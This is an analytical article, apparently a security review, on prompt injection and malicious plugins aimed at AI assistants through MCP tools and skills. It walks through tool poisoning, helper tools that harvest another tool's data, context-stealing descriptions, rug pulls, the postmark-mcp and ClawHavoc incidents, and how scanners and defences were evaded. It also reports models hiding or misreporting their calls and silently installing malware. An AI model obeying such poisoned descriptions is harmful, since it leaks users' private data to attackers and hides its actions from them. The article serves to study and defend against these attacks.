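Tool poisoning succeeds when the model has the tool's full description in its context and follows the instructions in it, and the client hides the arguments of the resulting tool call from the user.

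Most clients give the model the full description by default. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* that the MCP specification doesn't require clients to validate descriptions. Five of the seven clients they examined had no automatic check. Some clients show descriptions on a settings page when the user adds a server, but users typically don't see the full text when a tool runs. Microsoft warned in June 2026 that changing a tool's metadata can redirect an agent as effectively as changing the agent's system prompt.

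Shadowing should be less likely in applications that load a tool's definition only when the model searches for it. In the hotel example, the model would have no reason to look for a currency tool, so the converter's rule would probably not enter the context.

Models are less certain to follow the hidden instructions than they were in April 2025. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested a nearly identical adding tool in seven clients in November 2025. Cursor still read both private files and passed them to the tool without a warning. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue refused when running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper rated Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Langflow as partly protected because the tool could still obtain the files if the user had configured access to them.

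Claude Code and Claude Desktop used the same model but got different ratings, which suggests that the client matters too. Cursor's failure is harder to attribute because its default setting could use several models. Huang and colleagues credit the three refusals to the model, so switching Continue to a weaker model might remove the protection. The study rates each client but doesn't report success rates, so it can't show how consistently a client would refuse.

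If the model follows the hidden instructions, the approval window may be the user's last chance to stop the theft, because the stolen file or altered recipient has to appear in the arguments of some tool call. In Invariant's first experiment, Cursor's window left out the part of the arguments that would have revealed the theft. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the attacker had the model put a long run of spaces before the stolen messages to help hide them. Cursor hid horizontal scrollbars by default, so the user saw an unfamiliar phone number and the greeting, but the stolen messages were off the edge of the screen.

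Other clients have a milder form of the problem. In the seven-client test, Huang and colleagues rated only Cline "high" for the visibility of arguments, and rated Cursor and Langflow lowest. But in their threat-modelling study, they found that even Cline, like Claude Desktop, makes users scroll sideways to read a long value in full.

Cursor later let users expand a tool call to read its arguments, but in July 2026 users found that this option had disappeared. They reported in a thread on Cursor's forum, *Can not see call args in mcp tool calls*, that the approval prompt showed the tool's name but not what the model was sending to it. Some used MCP to run database commands and could no longer read them before approving them. Cursor confirmed the fault, which lasted about a month, until a user reported that a test version built on August 7 had fixed it.

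In the meantime, Cursor advised users to have the assistant state the exact arguments before each call. This can catch an accidental error, but it is a poor defence against tool poisoning because the description can instruct the model to misreport the arguments. Invariant's descriptions had already instructed the model to hide its actions from the user. Only the client can show what the model is actually about to send. Even a complete display protects only users who read it, and those who have turned on automatic approval never see it.

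## Helper tools that ask for other tools' data

The description of Invariant Labs' adding tool included an instruction for the model to read a private key. Addition doesn't require a key, so anyone who read the full description would have seen that something was wrong. A more careful author can make the data theft look like part of the service by writing a plugin that offers to help with another tool and needs that tool's data to do so.

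*Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this "cross-tool harvesting and polluting". Harvesting means collecting another tool's data, and polluting means changing it. The attacker's tool is a helper that offers to prepare, check or explain what goes into another tool or comes out of it. Unlike the malicious tool in shadowing, the helper has to run, because it receives the data through its own arguments.

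### Why the model calls the helper

Many tools need input in a form that users rarely supply. LangChain, a popular framework for building AI agents, includes a tool that looks up financial news on Yahoo by a company's ticker, such as AAPL for Apple, but most users would type the company's name. Li and colleagues added a helper that offered to convert names into tickers, and the model called it just before the news tool. The model didn't need the helper, since without it the model supplied the tickers itself and used the news tool correctly. The researchers suggest that models tend to rely on information from a tool over their own knowledge, which may be out of date.

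Other helpers exploited awkward formats. LangChain's YouTube search tool expects keywords and a number separated by a comma, and the model first called a helper described as combining the two. An attack using a helper described as a checker for JSON, a common format for structured data, worked whether or not the helper contained any checking code. The researchers also made helpers that explained error messages, screened the user's request for attacks, and looked for security flaws in database commands. The screening tool is especially useful to a thief because it runs at the start of a task and receives the user's whole request.

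In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Liao and Cui (2025) describe a helper tool for Yelp, a service for finding restaurants and other businesses. Models usually ignored the helper when it only offered to tidy up the location the user had typed. They started calling it when its server supplied a new description with an order to use it before Yelp. A scanner could look for orders like this, but it would also flag legitimate tools, such as one of LangChain's own database tools, whose description includes the phrase "ALWAYS USE THIS".

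Attackers can also use advertising language in a tool's description. Li and colleagues gave the model Qwen2.5 a choice between Google Search and a search tool described as "optimized for low-latency responses", and it chose the second for all 30 test questions.

### A location checker that collects addresses

One of the researchers' examples targets a tool that finds the nearest airport.

1. The user asks for the airport nearest to Cali, in Colombia. The user's own address is already in the context from earlier in the conversation.
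2. The assistant has the airport tool and a helper named LocationValidator. The helper's description offers to put the location into the right format and to warn the user if it doesn't match where they are now.
3. The model calls the helper and passes it both "Cali" and the user's address.
4. The helper returns "Cali" in the right format and sends the address to the attacker's server.
5. The model calls the airport tool and gives the user a correct answer.

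The stated reason for wanting the address is quite good. Li and colleagues point out that people sometimes book flights from the wrong airport because two cities share a name. An honest location checker could work the same way, and the user could not tell from the answer that this one had kept the address.

The author can request the address in the tool's description, in an argument's description, or through an argument's name. Models generally filled in an argument named for the user's current location even if the tool's description didn't mention it. Someone who read only that description would see an offer to format locations.

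Such a helper can also pollute data by changing what another tool receives or returns. The YouTube helper could replace a search for a political candidate with a search for a scandal about the candidate. Another helper ran after a stock market tool and raised the prices it reported by 10%. A helper that offered to check recipients' email addresses could return the attacker's address, which the model would then pass to the tool that sends the message.

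### The test on 66 tools

Li and colleagues built a program called Chord that attacks tools automatically. Chord has a language model read the target tool's description, write a suitable helper, and make up user requests that require the target. It then runs an agent that has both tools. Writing the helpers for a target took about 1.3 seconds and cost about a cent, according to the earlier version of the paper. Chord tried one helper designed to run before the target and another to run after it, with five requests for each.

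The researchers collected 281 tools from LangChain and a similar framework, Llama-Index, and ran 66 of them without paid accounts or a complicated setup. Chord got the model to call a helper alongside 50 of the 66 tools. The helpers harvested data from 48 of these hijacked tools (96%) and polluted the data of 45 (90%). The paper's introduction gives these shares as 72% and 68% of the hijacked tools, but its table shows that those percentages are of all 66.

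The target tools worked normally, and the helper influenced the model rather than the target, so this does not mean that three quarters of the tools have a bug. A tool counted as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one of five rounds. Many attacks worked much more often than that, and in both frameworks the typical hijacked tool had a helper called before it in every round.

Helpers harvested data from 45 tools when they ran before the target but from only 31 when they ran after it. The second figure matters more for the user with four plugins, because a helper that runs before the email connector would normally see only a search request, while one that runs after it could receive the emails. The project's web page, also titled *Les Dissonances*, lists the result for each vulnerable tool. LangChain's file reader appears only in the list for helpers that ran first, and such a helper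 would normally receive a file's path, not its contents. No email tool appears in any of the lists.

The harvested data also varied widely in value. It included physical addresses, medical searches and the contents of documents, but also company names, titles of research papers and search dates. One of the tools with a perfect harvesting score only makes the agent pause, so the helper presumably received little more than the length of the pause. The count of 48 shows that models readily give helpers data related to the task, but not that 48 tools would have leaked a secret.

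GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote the helpers and ran most of the tests. The researchers then tried the LangChain helpers on two other models. GPT-4o called helpers before the target in 75.2% of rounds, compared with 57.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 25.9% for Llama-4-Scout. Llama-4-Scout often failed because it used tools badly, for example by calling the helper and the target at the same time or by inventing a tool's name. Li and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning tend to be more vulnerable because they understand how the helper relates to the target. This is plausible, but they tested only three models, and a still stronger model might also notice that a request is excessive.

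### Why existing protections did not stop the helpers

Li and colleagues picked ten of the hijacked tools at random and repeated the attacks with four protections, one at a time. Two of these target instructions in a tool's output. Spotlighting puts markers around the output and tells the model not to obey anything inside them. A prompt injection detector is a small model that labels the output as safe or unsafe. The helpers returned only data, such as a ticker or a formatted location, so their output contained no instructions for either method to catch.

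The third protection, based on a privacy system named AirGapAgent, checks the arguments of each call and removes anything the user's request doesn't require. The data the helpers requested fitted the task, so the check failed to identify it as unnecessary. The fourth, a tool filter, uses a model to drop unneeded tools before the task begins. It removed many of the helpers but sometimes the legitimate tool as well. For a question about stock prices, it dropped both the helper and the search engine that could have found the answer. Li, Liao and Cui also got past the filter by adding a sentence to the helper's description that called the tool "necessary".

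None of the four protections clearly reduced harvesting. When the helper ran before the target, it harvested data 49% of the time with no protection and 50% to 59% of the time with one. When it ran after the target, it did so 46% of the time with no protection and 40% to 61% of the time with one. The protections are unlikely to have made the attack easier, and the researchers attribute the increases to random variation in the models' behaviour.

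Li and colleagues also tried two systems that change how the agent itself works. One, IsolateGPT, runs each tool separately and asks the user before one tool receives another's data. They gave it a tool that looks up taxi fares and a helper that offered to add tax and tips. In all 10 trials, IsolateGPT planned to run the helper straight after the fare tool. The user could still have refused to let the helper receive the data. The researchers argue that people tire of such questions, but they did not test this.

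ACE, the other system, first writes a plan without looking at the installed tools, so their descriptions can't influence it. It then chooses the tool that best matches each step. Against ACE, the researchers used a rival fare tool instead of a helper. The rival tool's description matched the plan's wording more closely than the real tool's did, and ACE chose the rival every time.

### The weather server and the bank balance

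The weather server that Croce and South used to take a bank balance from Claude Desktop also disguised the theft as a series of helpful steps, set out in a ready-made prompt. The stated reason for checking the balance was to decide whether to suggest a taxi or public transport, and the stated reason for sending the data out was "improving our service". The user had to insert this prompt into the conversation, so an ordinary question about the weather might not have started the attack.

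This was a single demonstration in which one of the researchers approved every call, so it gives no success rate. Croce and South assumed that a real user would approve the calls too, though they acknowledge that a careful user might wonder why a weather service needed to send data to an outside address. The bank's access token expired after 30 hours, so the attack would work only on someone who had signed in recently.

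The demonstration is better evidence of how little an attacker needs. The setup took less than two hours and cost nothing, and a free website received the stolen data. Croce and South recommend that servers declare, when the user installs them, which other servers they need to interact with. A user who saw a banking server on a weather server's list could question it during installation, instead of having to notice the problem while getting a forecast.

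### Descriptions trained to collect the conversation

Li and colleagues designed each helper for a particular target. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLeak*, developed tools that request the context itself and can work even if the attacker doesn't know what else the user has installed. For the theft to succeed, they write, the model must choose the malicious tool and copy the context into its arguments, and the tool's code must send those arguments to the attacker. If the plugin runs on the attacker's own machine, the attacker receives the arguments as soon as the model calls the plugin.

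The researchers concentrated on the second condition, which earlier work had largely neglected. They had one language model write names and descriptions for tools, and tested these on an agent serving simulated users. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding descriptions that got the agent both to choose the tool and to copy the context accurately. The resulting descriptions read like ordinary product text. They present the tool as a sensible starting point for a class of tasks and imply that it needs complete information to work properly.

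Jia and colleagues tested the malicious tools on 200 new simulated users, each with a few legitimate tools. They ran separate attacks on the user's current request, the earlier conversation, and the list of installed tools. The table shows how often each model called the malicious tool.

| Model | Current request | Earlier conversation | List of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B (used in training the attack) | 92% | 89% | 86% |
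| Qwen-3.5-9B | 82% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 67% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71% | 70% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63% | 66% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 65% | 56% |

A call may not deliver all the data, so the researchers also measured how accurately the model copied it. For text, they counted the edits needed to turn the tool's arguments into the original, divided by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1, so an exact copy scores 1. Across these models, the current request scored 0.91 or higher and the earlier conversation scored 0.71 to 0.96. The arguments contained 65% to 92% of the names on the tool list. These scores cover only the cases in which the model called the tool, but across all users, the attacker would get about 56% of the tool names with Qwen-3-8B.

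Leaking the current request may not be serious, since many legitimate tools receive much of it anyway. The earlier conversation is more worrying because it can include things the user said for another purpose. In this test, however, the earlier conversation was three exchanges that GPT-4o had written on the same subject as the request. The researchers did not test whether a model would pass on an unrelated conversation, such as one about the user's health, as readily.

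A model can choose a malicious tool without handing over much data. Jia and colleagues adapted ToolHijacker, an earlier attack designed to make models choose a particular tool. In the tool-list test, Qwen-3-8B called the adapted attack's tool for 69% of users, but those calls included only 29% of the names on average. A test that counts only how often a model picks a malicious tool can therefore overstate how much data the user loses.

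The researchers also tried the attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained the attack on a different model and gave Claude Code 20 tools. It chose the malicious one in 22 of 100 cases, and the copies were fairly accurate, with an average score of 0.77. Claude may be more resistant than the models in the table, but the longer list of tools may also have helped, since the attack on Qwen became less effective as the number of tools grew. The test measured the model's choices without asking users to approve the calls.

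Jia and colleagues say that newer and more capable models tend to be more vulnerable, and give much the same reason as Li and colleagues, but their figures are mixed. GPT-5.1 called the malicious tool more often than GPT-4.1 did, but the small Qwen-3.5-9B called it more often than GPT-5.1 in two of the three tests. Claude's result doesn't fit the pattern either, though it is hard to compare because the conditions were different.

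#### Tests of defences against ContextLeak

Scanners that read the tools' names and descriptions missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious ones. Jia and colleagues tested four scanners on 200 malicious tools and 200 honest ones. Three were general detectors of prompt injection (PromptGuard, DataSentinel and PromptArmor), and the fourth was the description checker in MCPScan, a scanner made for MCP. They rarely flagged honest tools either, so there may be room for a stricter threshold, but the descriptions contain no obvious command for a scanner to find.

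The other defences were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to resist prompt injection. The original model called the malicious tool for between 34% and 67% of users, depending on the kind of context. The training methods StruQ and SecAlign reduced this to 10% or less. Meta-SecAlign, a later method, made almost no difference.

Jia and colleagues attribute the success of StruQ and SecAlign mainly to a loss of ability to use tools, but the evidence for this is weak. Without any attack, the original model chose the correct tool only 18% of the time, and the two retrained versions did so 15% and 17% of the time. The quality of the arguments fell further, from 3.55 out of 10 to 2.83 and 2.57, but successful attacks fell much more than either measure. The bigger problem is that the original model usually picked the wrong tool, so tests on it are a poor guide to how these methods would work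 in an assistant that people actually use.

In ContextLeak, the malicious tool was usually the first and only one that the model called, so no other tool had returned any data for it to steal. The attack could reveal what the user had typed about an email, but the researchers did not show that it could take the email itself from a connector, which they leave to future work. Li and colleagues tested helpers that ran after their target tools, which is closer to this kind of theft, but these worked less reliably than helpers that ran first.

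### When a tool asks for too much

*AgentRaft* (2026) uses the term "data over-exposure" when an agent may send an outside recipient private information that the user didn't intend to share. In its example, an agent reads a file and puts the relevant part into an email. This requires moving data from one tool to the other, so a rule against moving data would prevent the task as well as the leak. The difficulty is deciding how much data the second tool should get.

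Suppose the developer of the currency converter adds a tool that finds the total in a bill. The tool has to receive the bill, and a hotel bill can also contain the guest's name, home address and travel dates. The model could find the total itself and pass on only the number, but the experiment with tickers suggests it might well use the tool anyway. An honest developer and a thief could publish this tool with the same description and arguments, and the client can't inspect the server to see what either does with the bill. Li and colleagues note that LangChain and Llama-Index don't require tools to have a privacy policy, so the user may not even have a promise about how the bill will be used.

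A stricter test than relevance to the task is whether the tool could do its advertised job without the data. Relevance is too weak because the user's address is relevant to a location check, and a bank balance is relevant to advice about taxis. A ticker converter needs a company's name but not the conversation around it. A JSON checker needs the text, but it could run on the user's machine with no network connection. The location checker would fail the stricter test if its description offered only to format locations. It would pass if it openly offered to compare the location with the user's own, because that job requires the address.

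The stricter test also helps little with tools whose job is to read everything. A translation tool needs the whole letter, and a tool that screens requests for attacks needs the whole request. Companies already offer legitimate screening tools through LangChain, so a malicious one would not look unusual.

Li, Liao and Cui expect that ordinary users, if asked to decide, would have trouble judging a request that fits the task, especially when the tool does what it promised. An automatic check of the arguments would have the same problem, and Jia and colleagues warn that a strict check would break legitimate tools that need context. They don't offer a way to tell which requests are legitimate.

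Limiting what tools receive would be useful even when the developer is honest. If a bill reader keeps every bill, the user's address and travel dates remain on the developer's server, where someone else could steal them.

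## Working tools with malicious code, and tools that change after approval

To send an email, an assistant has to give the email tool the recipient's address, the subject, the text and any attachments. A malicious tool can send the email as requested and also pass a copy to the plugin's author. This doesn't require deceiving the model, because the tool's description is true and the call is the one the user wanted. Even a client that displays every argument in full would not reveal the theft, which happens inside the plugin after the call.

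### The postmark-mcp package

Companies use Postmark to send email from their own software. In September 2025 its official MCP server was on GitHub, but Postmark had not published it on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers install packages. On September 15, an npm user called phanpak uploaded a copy under the same name, postmark-mcp. The copy still listed a Postmark employee as the author.

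The first versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17 according to The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025), added a line that blind-copied outgoing mail to the attacker's address. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) compared the last clean version with 1.0.18 and found no other notable change. Snyk published the code, which worked as follows.

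1. The user asks the assistant to send an email.
2. The model calls the tool with the recipient, subject and text. The schema has no argument for blind copies.
3. The server's code builds the message and adds the attacker's address as a hidden recipient.
4. The server passes the message to the real Postmark service, using the user's own credentials.
5. Postmark delivers the email to both addresses.
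6. The server tells the model that the email has gone to the intended recipient.

Neither the call nor the result contained the attacker's address, so it never entered the model's context. A filter on the user's network would probably have missed the copy too, even if it blocked the attacker's domain as Snyk advised, because Postmark's servers delivered the copy and the plugin had to reach those servers to work. The evidence was in the logs of sent mail, which both Snyk and Postmark told users to check.

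The security company Koi Security discovered the line when its monitoring system flagged a change in the package's behaviour. The company contacted the developer, who did not reply but had deleted the package from npm by the time Koi Security published its report on September 25. The package kept working and copying mail for people who had already installed it, until they removed it.

### How much mail the attacker received

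Nobody has published a count of the stolen emails. The Hacker News reports that the package was downloaded 1,643 times in total. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in the open vulnerability database OSV, confirms that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16.

Koi Security calls its much-repeated figure of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day a "guestimate". The company started with 1,500 downloads a week, the only measured number, and assumed that 20% were in active use, that each of those was a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The estimate also assumes that the plugin copied every email, but in the code Snyk published, the tool for ordinary emails has the hidden recipient and a second tool, which sends emails from templates, does not. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* refers to 15,000 users, which is probably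 a slip for 1,500, since 20% of 1,500 gives the 300 organisations in the estimate.

The sources also give different impressions of how long the package was harmless. Koi Security describes a tool that developers had come to rely on and warns that such a tool can be legitimate "for months". Postmark says the attacker built trust over 15 versions. But Snyk's timeline dates version 1.0.0 to September 15 and version 1.0.18 to September 17, so all the clean versions came out within about two days. The malicious versions were then available for about eight days.

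Anyone who installed the newest version after September 17 got the malicious code from the start, so the attacker depended more on Postmark's name than on the package's record of good behaviour. Checking whether Postmark had an official npm package would have protected all of these users, while watching for changes would have helped only those who had installed one of the early versions.

### Rug pulls

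For those early users, the update was a rug pull, a change that makes a plugin malicious after the user has approved it. The plugin's author can change the code or the description, and the two kinds of change leave different traces.

Changes to a package installed on the user's machine arrive as a new version, which the user can compare with the old one or decline to install. If the server runs on its author's machine, the author can change the code at any time without changing the tool's name, description or arguments, and the user has no copy of the code to compare.

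The client receives any change to a tool's description the next time it asks the server for its list of tools, and could then compare the new description with the one the user approved. Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration worked because the client accepted the new description without asking the user for approval again.

Some skills can change what they do without an update. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described one called money-radar in 2026. It offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Each time someone used it, its instructions made the assistant fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time by editing the list. Pinning, which means fixing a plugin at the version the user approved,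 would not have prevented this, because the skill's own files stayed the same. A publisher could also use this arrangement to give the assistant instructions about the user's mail.

### Microsoft's invoice scenario

In June 2026 Microsoft walked through an example of a rug pull on a company's finance team. The team has built an assistant in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents, to help analysts with suppliers' invoices. The assistant has access to a database of approved suppliers, an Outlook connector for correspondence, and a third-party MCP server that checks suppliers' bank details. The person responsible for the service approved that server, but nobody did a separate security review.

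1. **Changed description.** A developer updates the server that checks bank details. The tool's name and the summary shown to users stay the same, but the full description now tells the model to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices, summarize them and add the summary to its call. The stated reason is fraud detection.
2. **No new approval.** The assistant picks up the new description automatically. If the company's settings don't require a fresh review when a description changes, the new instructions take effect at once.
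3. **Routine question.** An analyst asks about a supplier. The model gathers the invoices, which the analyst is allowed to see, and passes the summary to the tool as part of the check.
4. **Invoices sent out.** The server returns a believable answer saying that the details are valid, and sends the summary on to the attacker. The analyst sees only the answer.

This scenario illustrates a pattern, not a particular incident. Microsoft says attackers used such techniques against a growing range of business agents in 2026, but it names no victim and gives no figures. It also doesn't report testing the description on a model, so the scenario can't show how often a model would comply.

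The postmark-mcp attacker did not have to persuade the model to hand over emails, because an email tool receives them in normal use. A tool that checks bank details has no reason to receive 30 invoices, so the attacker has to persuade the model, through the tool's description, to send them. As with other poisoned descriptions, the theft is then visible in the arguments of the call.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

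OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that became very popular in early 2026. Many users give it access to their files, email and messaging accounts. Users can extend it with skills from a marketplace called ClawHub, where at the time anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish.

Koi Security's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. The company judged 341 of them malicious, about 12%, and attributed 335 of those to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By February 16, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and the count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

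*ClawHavoc*, an investigation by the Chinese security company Antiy, gives a higher figure of 1,184 by February 5. Antiy counted every malicious package in ClawHub's history, including those the operators had already removed. It traced them to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. Most of the uploading began on January 31, when seven accounts published 386 malicious skills.

The skills were presented as tools that many OpenClaw users would want. Koi Security counted 111 for cryptocurrency, 57 for summarizing or downloading YouTube videos, 34 for the betting site Polymarket, and 28 for updating software. Another 29 had names close to ClawHub's, to catch people who mistyped it. Seventeen were presented as connectors for Gmail and other Google services, which a user who wanted to connect their email might search for.

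Most of them carried no malicious program themselves. Their documentation was long and professional, and listed a helper program under "Prerequisites". The instructions had Windows users download it in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't open, and had Mac users paste a command into the terminal.

On Macs, the helper was Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. According to Koi Security, it takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram chats, keys for logging in to other machines, and files from the desktop and documents folders. The security company Trend Micro examined two samples and found that this version also collected Apple Notes and the files of the password manager KeePass. The browser data included cookies, which a thief can use to get into a webmail account without going through the assistant.

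The number of victims is unknown. Antiy found 60 of the packages still online, with 14,285 downloads in total. But downloading a skill did no harm unless someone, or the assistant, then installed the helper.

#### Skills with the theft in their own code

Six of the 341 skills were not part of the main campaign, and three of these more closely resemble postmark-mcp. Two offered a search of Polymarket's betting markets, and their search code seemed to work. Koi Security found that a command about 180 lines into the code gave the attacker control of the user's computer whenever someone ran a search. The company suggests that the author put it there because reviewers tend to focus on what a program does during installation.

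The third was a weather skill named rankaj. It fetched real forecasts, but it also read the file where OpenClaw keeps its credentials and sent the contents to an outside address. Unlike Croce and South's weather server, rankaj didn't need the model to fetch the data it stole.

#### How common malicious skills are

ClawHub during ClawHavoc was an extreme case. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, about 0.16%. A few attackers can also upload most of the malicious skills in a marketplace. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills that had appeared on ClawHub and found that two accounts had uploaded 81% of them. The percentage of malicious skills in a marketplace therefore depends heavily on whether someone has recently flooded it, and is a poor measure of how many developers are dishonest.

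ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal, a Google service that runs a file through many antivirus scanners, and with a scanner called ClawScan. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. One delivered Atomic Stealer from the same address as the earlier campaign. That skill's author had added 22 megabytes of meaningless characters to a file, because many scanners skip files above a certain size.

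### MalTool and the detectors

The postmark-mcp line and the Polymarket backdoor were both small additions to working programs. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines how many kinds of harm such an addition could do and how well existing scanners would detect it. It sorts 13 malicious behaviours under the three properties that computer security traditionally tries to protect.

- **Confidentiality.** The tool sends its inputs to an outside server, saves them for later theft, sends out local files, searches for stored credentials, or uses those credentials without permission.
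- **Integrity.** It plants false records in the assistant's memory, deletes files, deletes database records, or downloads an attacker's program.
- **Availability.** It ties up the computer's main processor or its graphics processor, delays its answers, or encrypts files so that the assistant can't use them.

The researchers had language models write code for each behaviour, ran the code to check that it worked, and rejected anything too similar to what they already had. This gave them 1,300 standalone malicious tools. They also inserted malicious code into 5,727 real tools from public directories, at points where it would run every time the assistant called the tool. They ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and all of them did their advertised job and also carried out the malicious behaviour.

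GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro all produced working examples of every behaviour, at an average cost of 1.6 to 3.3 cents each, even though they were openly asked for malicious code.

Hu and colleagues then tested six scanners on the two malicious collections and on 1,147 repositories of ordinary tools. A seventh, combined scanner raised an alarm if any of the six did. The table averages the results over the 13 behaviours and over all the ordinary repositories.

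| Scanner | Standalone malicious tools missed | Altered real tools missed | Ordinary repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | over 99% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | under 1% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| All six combined | 26% | 8% | 66% |

The combined scanner achieved its 8% while also flagging two thirds of the ordinary repositories. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of the ordinary tools it had flagged and found nothing explicitly malicious. If it performed equally well on a collection like the one with 157 malicious skills among 98,380, it would flag more than 400 ordinary skills for every malicious one.

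Cisco's scanner detects data theft better than its averages suggest. It missed 14% of the altered tools that sent their inputs to an outside server and 20% of those that sent out local files, with almost no false alarms. Its average is poor because it missed nearly all the tools that wasted computing power or caused delays. It also did well on standalone tools that sent data out, but the researchers' instructions had fixed the name of the malicious function in those tools as "exfiltrate_data", which is more revealing than a name a real attacker would choose.

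Despite this failure, VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 real malicious skills from ClawHub in Guo and colleagues' tests. Most of those skills led to the same few malicious downloads, which antivirus companies could learn to recognize. It caught 99.3% of the real skills that delivered separate malware, but only 9.1% of the 33 that stole credentials. On the full set of 3,944 malicious skills, most of them generated to cover a wider range of attacks, it caught 21.6%. VirusTotal is useful against a mass campaign after the first reports of it, but offers little protection against a new malicious line in an otherwise legitimate program.

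Scanners also can't inspect the source code of a tool that runs on its author's machine, as Hu and colleagues point out.

### Prompt injection or ordinary malware

Microsoft's scenario depends on prompt injection, because the theft fails if the model ignores the new description. The postmark-mcp package, the Polymarket skills and rankaj are ordinary malware distributed as plugins. Snyk describes postmark-mcp as a backdoor in code, not an attack on the model. Even a model that ignored all injected instructions would still have used these tools to send emails, run searches and request forecasts.

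ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites are harder to classify, since either the user or the assistant may act on them. Antiy describes them as a trick on users, who read the documentation and install the helper themselves. Trend Micro found that OpenClaw could also follow the instructions. With GPT-4o, it either installed the program silently or kept prompting the user to install it, but with Claude Opus 4.5 it recognized the trick and stopped. The same difficulty appears in Guo and colleagues' paper, which presents a fake Google Workspace skill with such a prerequisite as an example of prompt injection, but also says that prompt injection is nearly absent from the skills they collected.

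Clearer examples are rare. Guo and colleagues found 12 skills, 1.7% of the total, that targeted the assistant's own goals, identity or instructions. Two of them redefined the assistant's purpose, and an accompanying script rewrote the assistant's prompt so that it would collect other agents' prompts and spread the attacker's project to those agents.

The distinction determines which defences can work. Training a model to resist injected instructions can stop the invoice theft or keep an assistant from installing a fake prerequisite, but it can't stop a user from pasting the command. The model's judgement helps against code like rankaj's only if the model reads the code before running it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates "instruction integrity", which means that every action can be traced to an instruction from the user, from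 "tool integrity", which means that a tool does only what it declares. The paper reviews six general defences for agents and finds that none provides tool integrity. Even CaMeL and Progent, which strictly limit an agent's calls, assume that tools do only what they declare.

Confining the code is the more natural defence against malware. If rankaj had been able to contact only the weather service and read only its own files, it could not have stolen the credentials. Postmark-mcp is a harder case because the plugin needed permission to send email through Postmark, and the theft required no other permission. A check outside the plugin would have had to compare the recipients in the model's call with those in the message that reached Postmark to catch it.

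## How often models obey a malicious tool, and whether training helps

A poisoned description, unlike malicious code, works only if the model follows it. Researchers usually measure how often this happens with the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model carries out the attacker's action.

### The MCPTox benchmark

Wang and colleagues built MCPTox from 45 working MCP servers with 353 tools in total. In each test, they gave a model the definitions of one server's tools, plus the definition of a poisoned tool. They had written the poisoned description with a language model's help and checked that one of the server's own tools could carry out the harmful action. They then gave the model being tested an ordinary request, such as creating a file or sending an email, and recorded which tools it called and with what arguments.

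The attack succeeded only if the model used a legitimate tool to follow the instruction in the poisoned description. It failed if the model ignored the description, called the poisoned tool, or recognized the instruction as suspicious and refused. The researchers excluded invalid responses from the calculation.

The test covered 16 models, four of them with reasoning mode both on and off, for a total of 20 settings. On average, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 at about 70%. Tool descriptions that changed an argument in a call the user wanted succeeded 46.7% of the time. The rate was 36.7% when the user asked for the poisoned tool's supposed function, and 26.7% when the tool was described as a background check. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't describe the assistants people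 use now.

The paper's abstract gives 1,348 test cases, but the numbers for the three designs add up to 1,497. The paper also refers to 10 categories of risk in one place and 11 in another. A discrepancy of about a tenth is unlikely to change the overall findings, but anyone repeating the test would need to know which set produced the published rates.

Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, at a rate below 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually just ignored the instruction. That protects the user that time, but the user gets no warning and the malicious plugin stays connected.

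In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure because the attack is no longer hidden behind a legitimate tool. But the call can still send data to the tool's author, as in ContextLeak, so the success rate excludes some outcomes that could harm a user. It also doesn't account for the client's approval window, which might have stopped some of the calls counted as successes.

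### Whether more capable models are easier to fool

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because they are better at following instructions. Their clearest evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which they could test at several sizes and with reasoning on or off.

| Qwen3 model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.0% | 41.8% |
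| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
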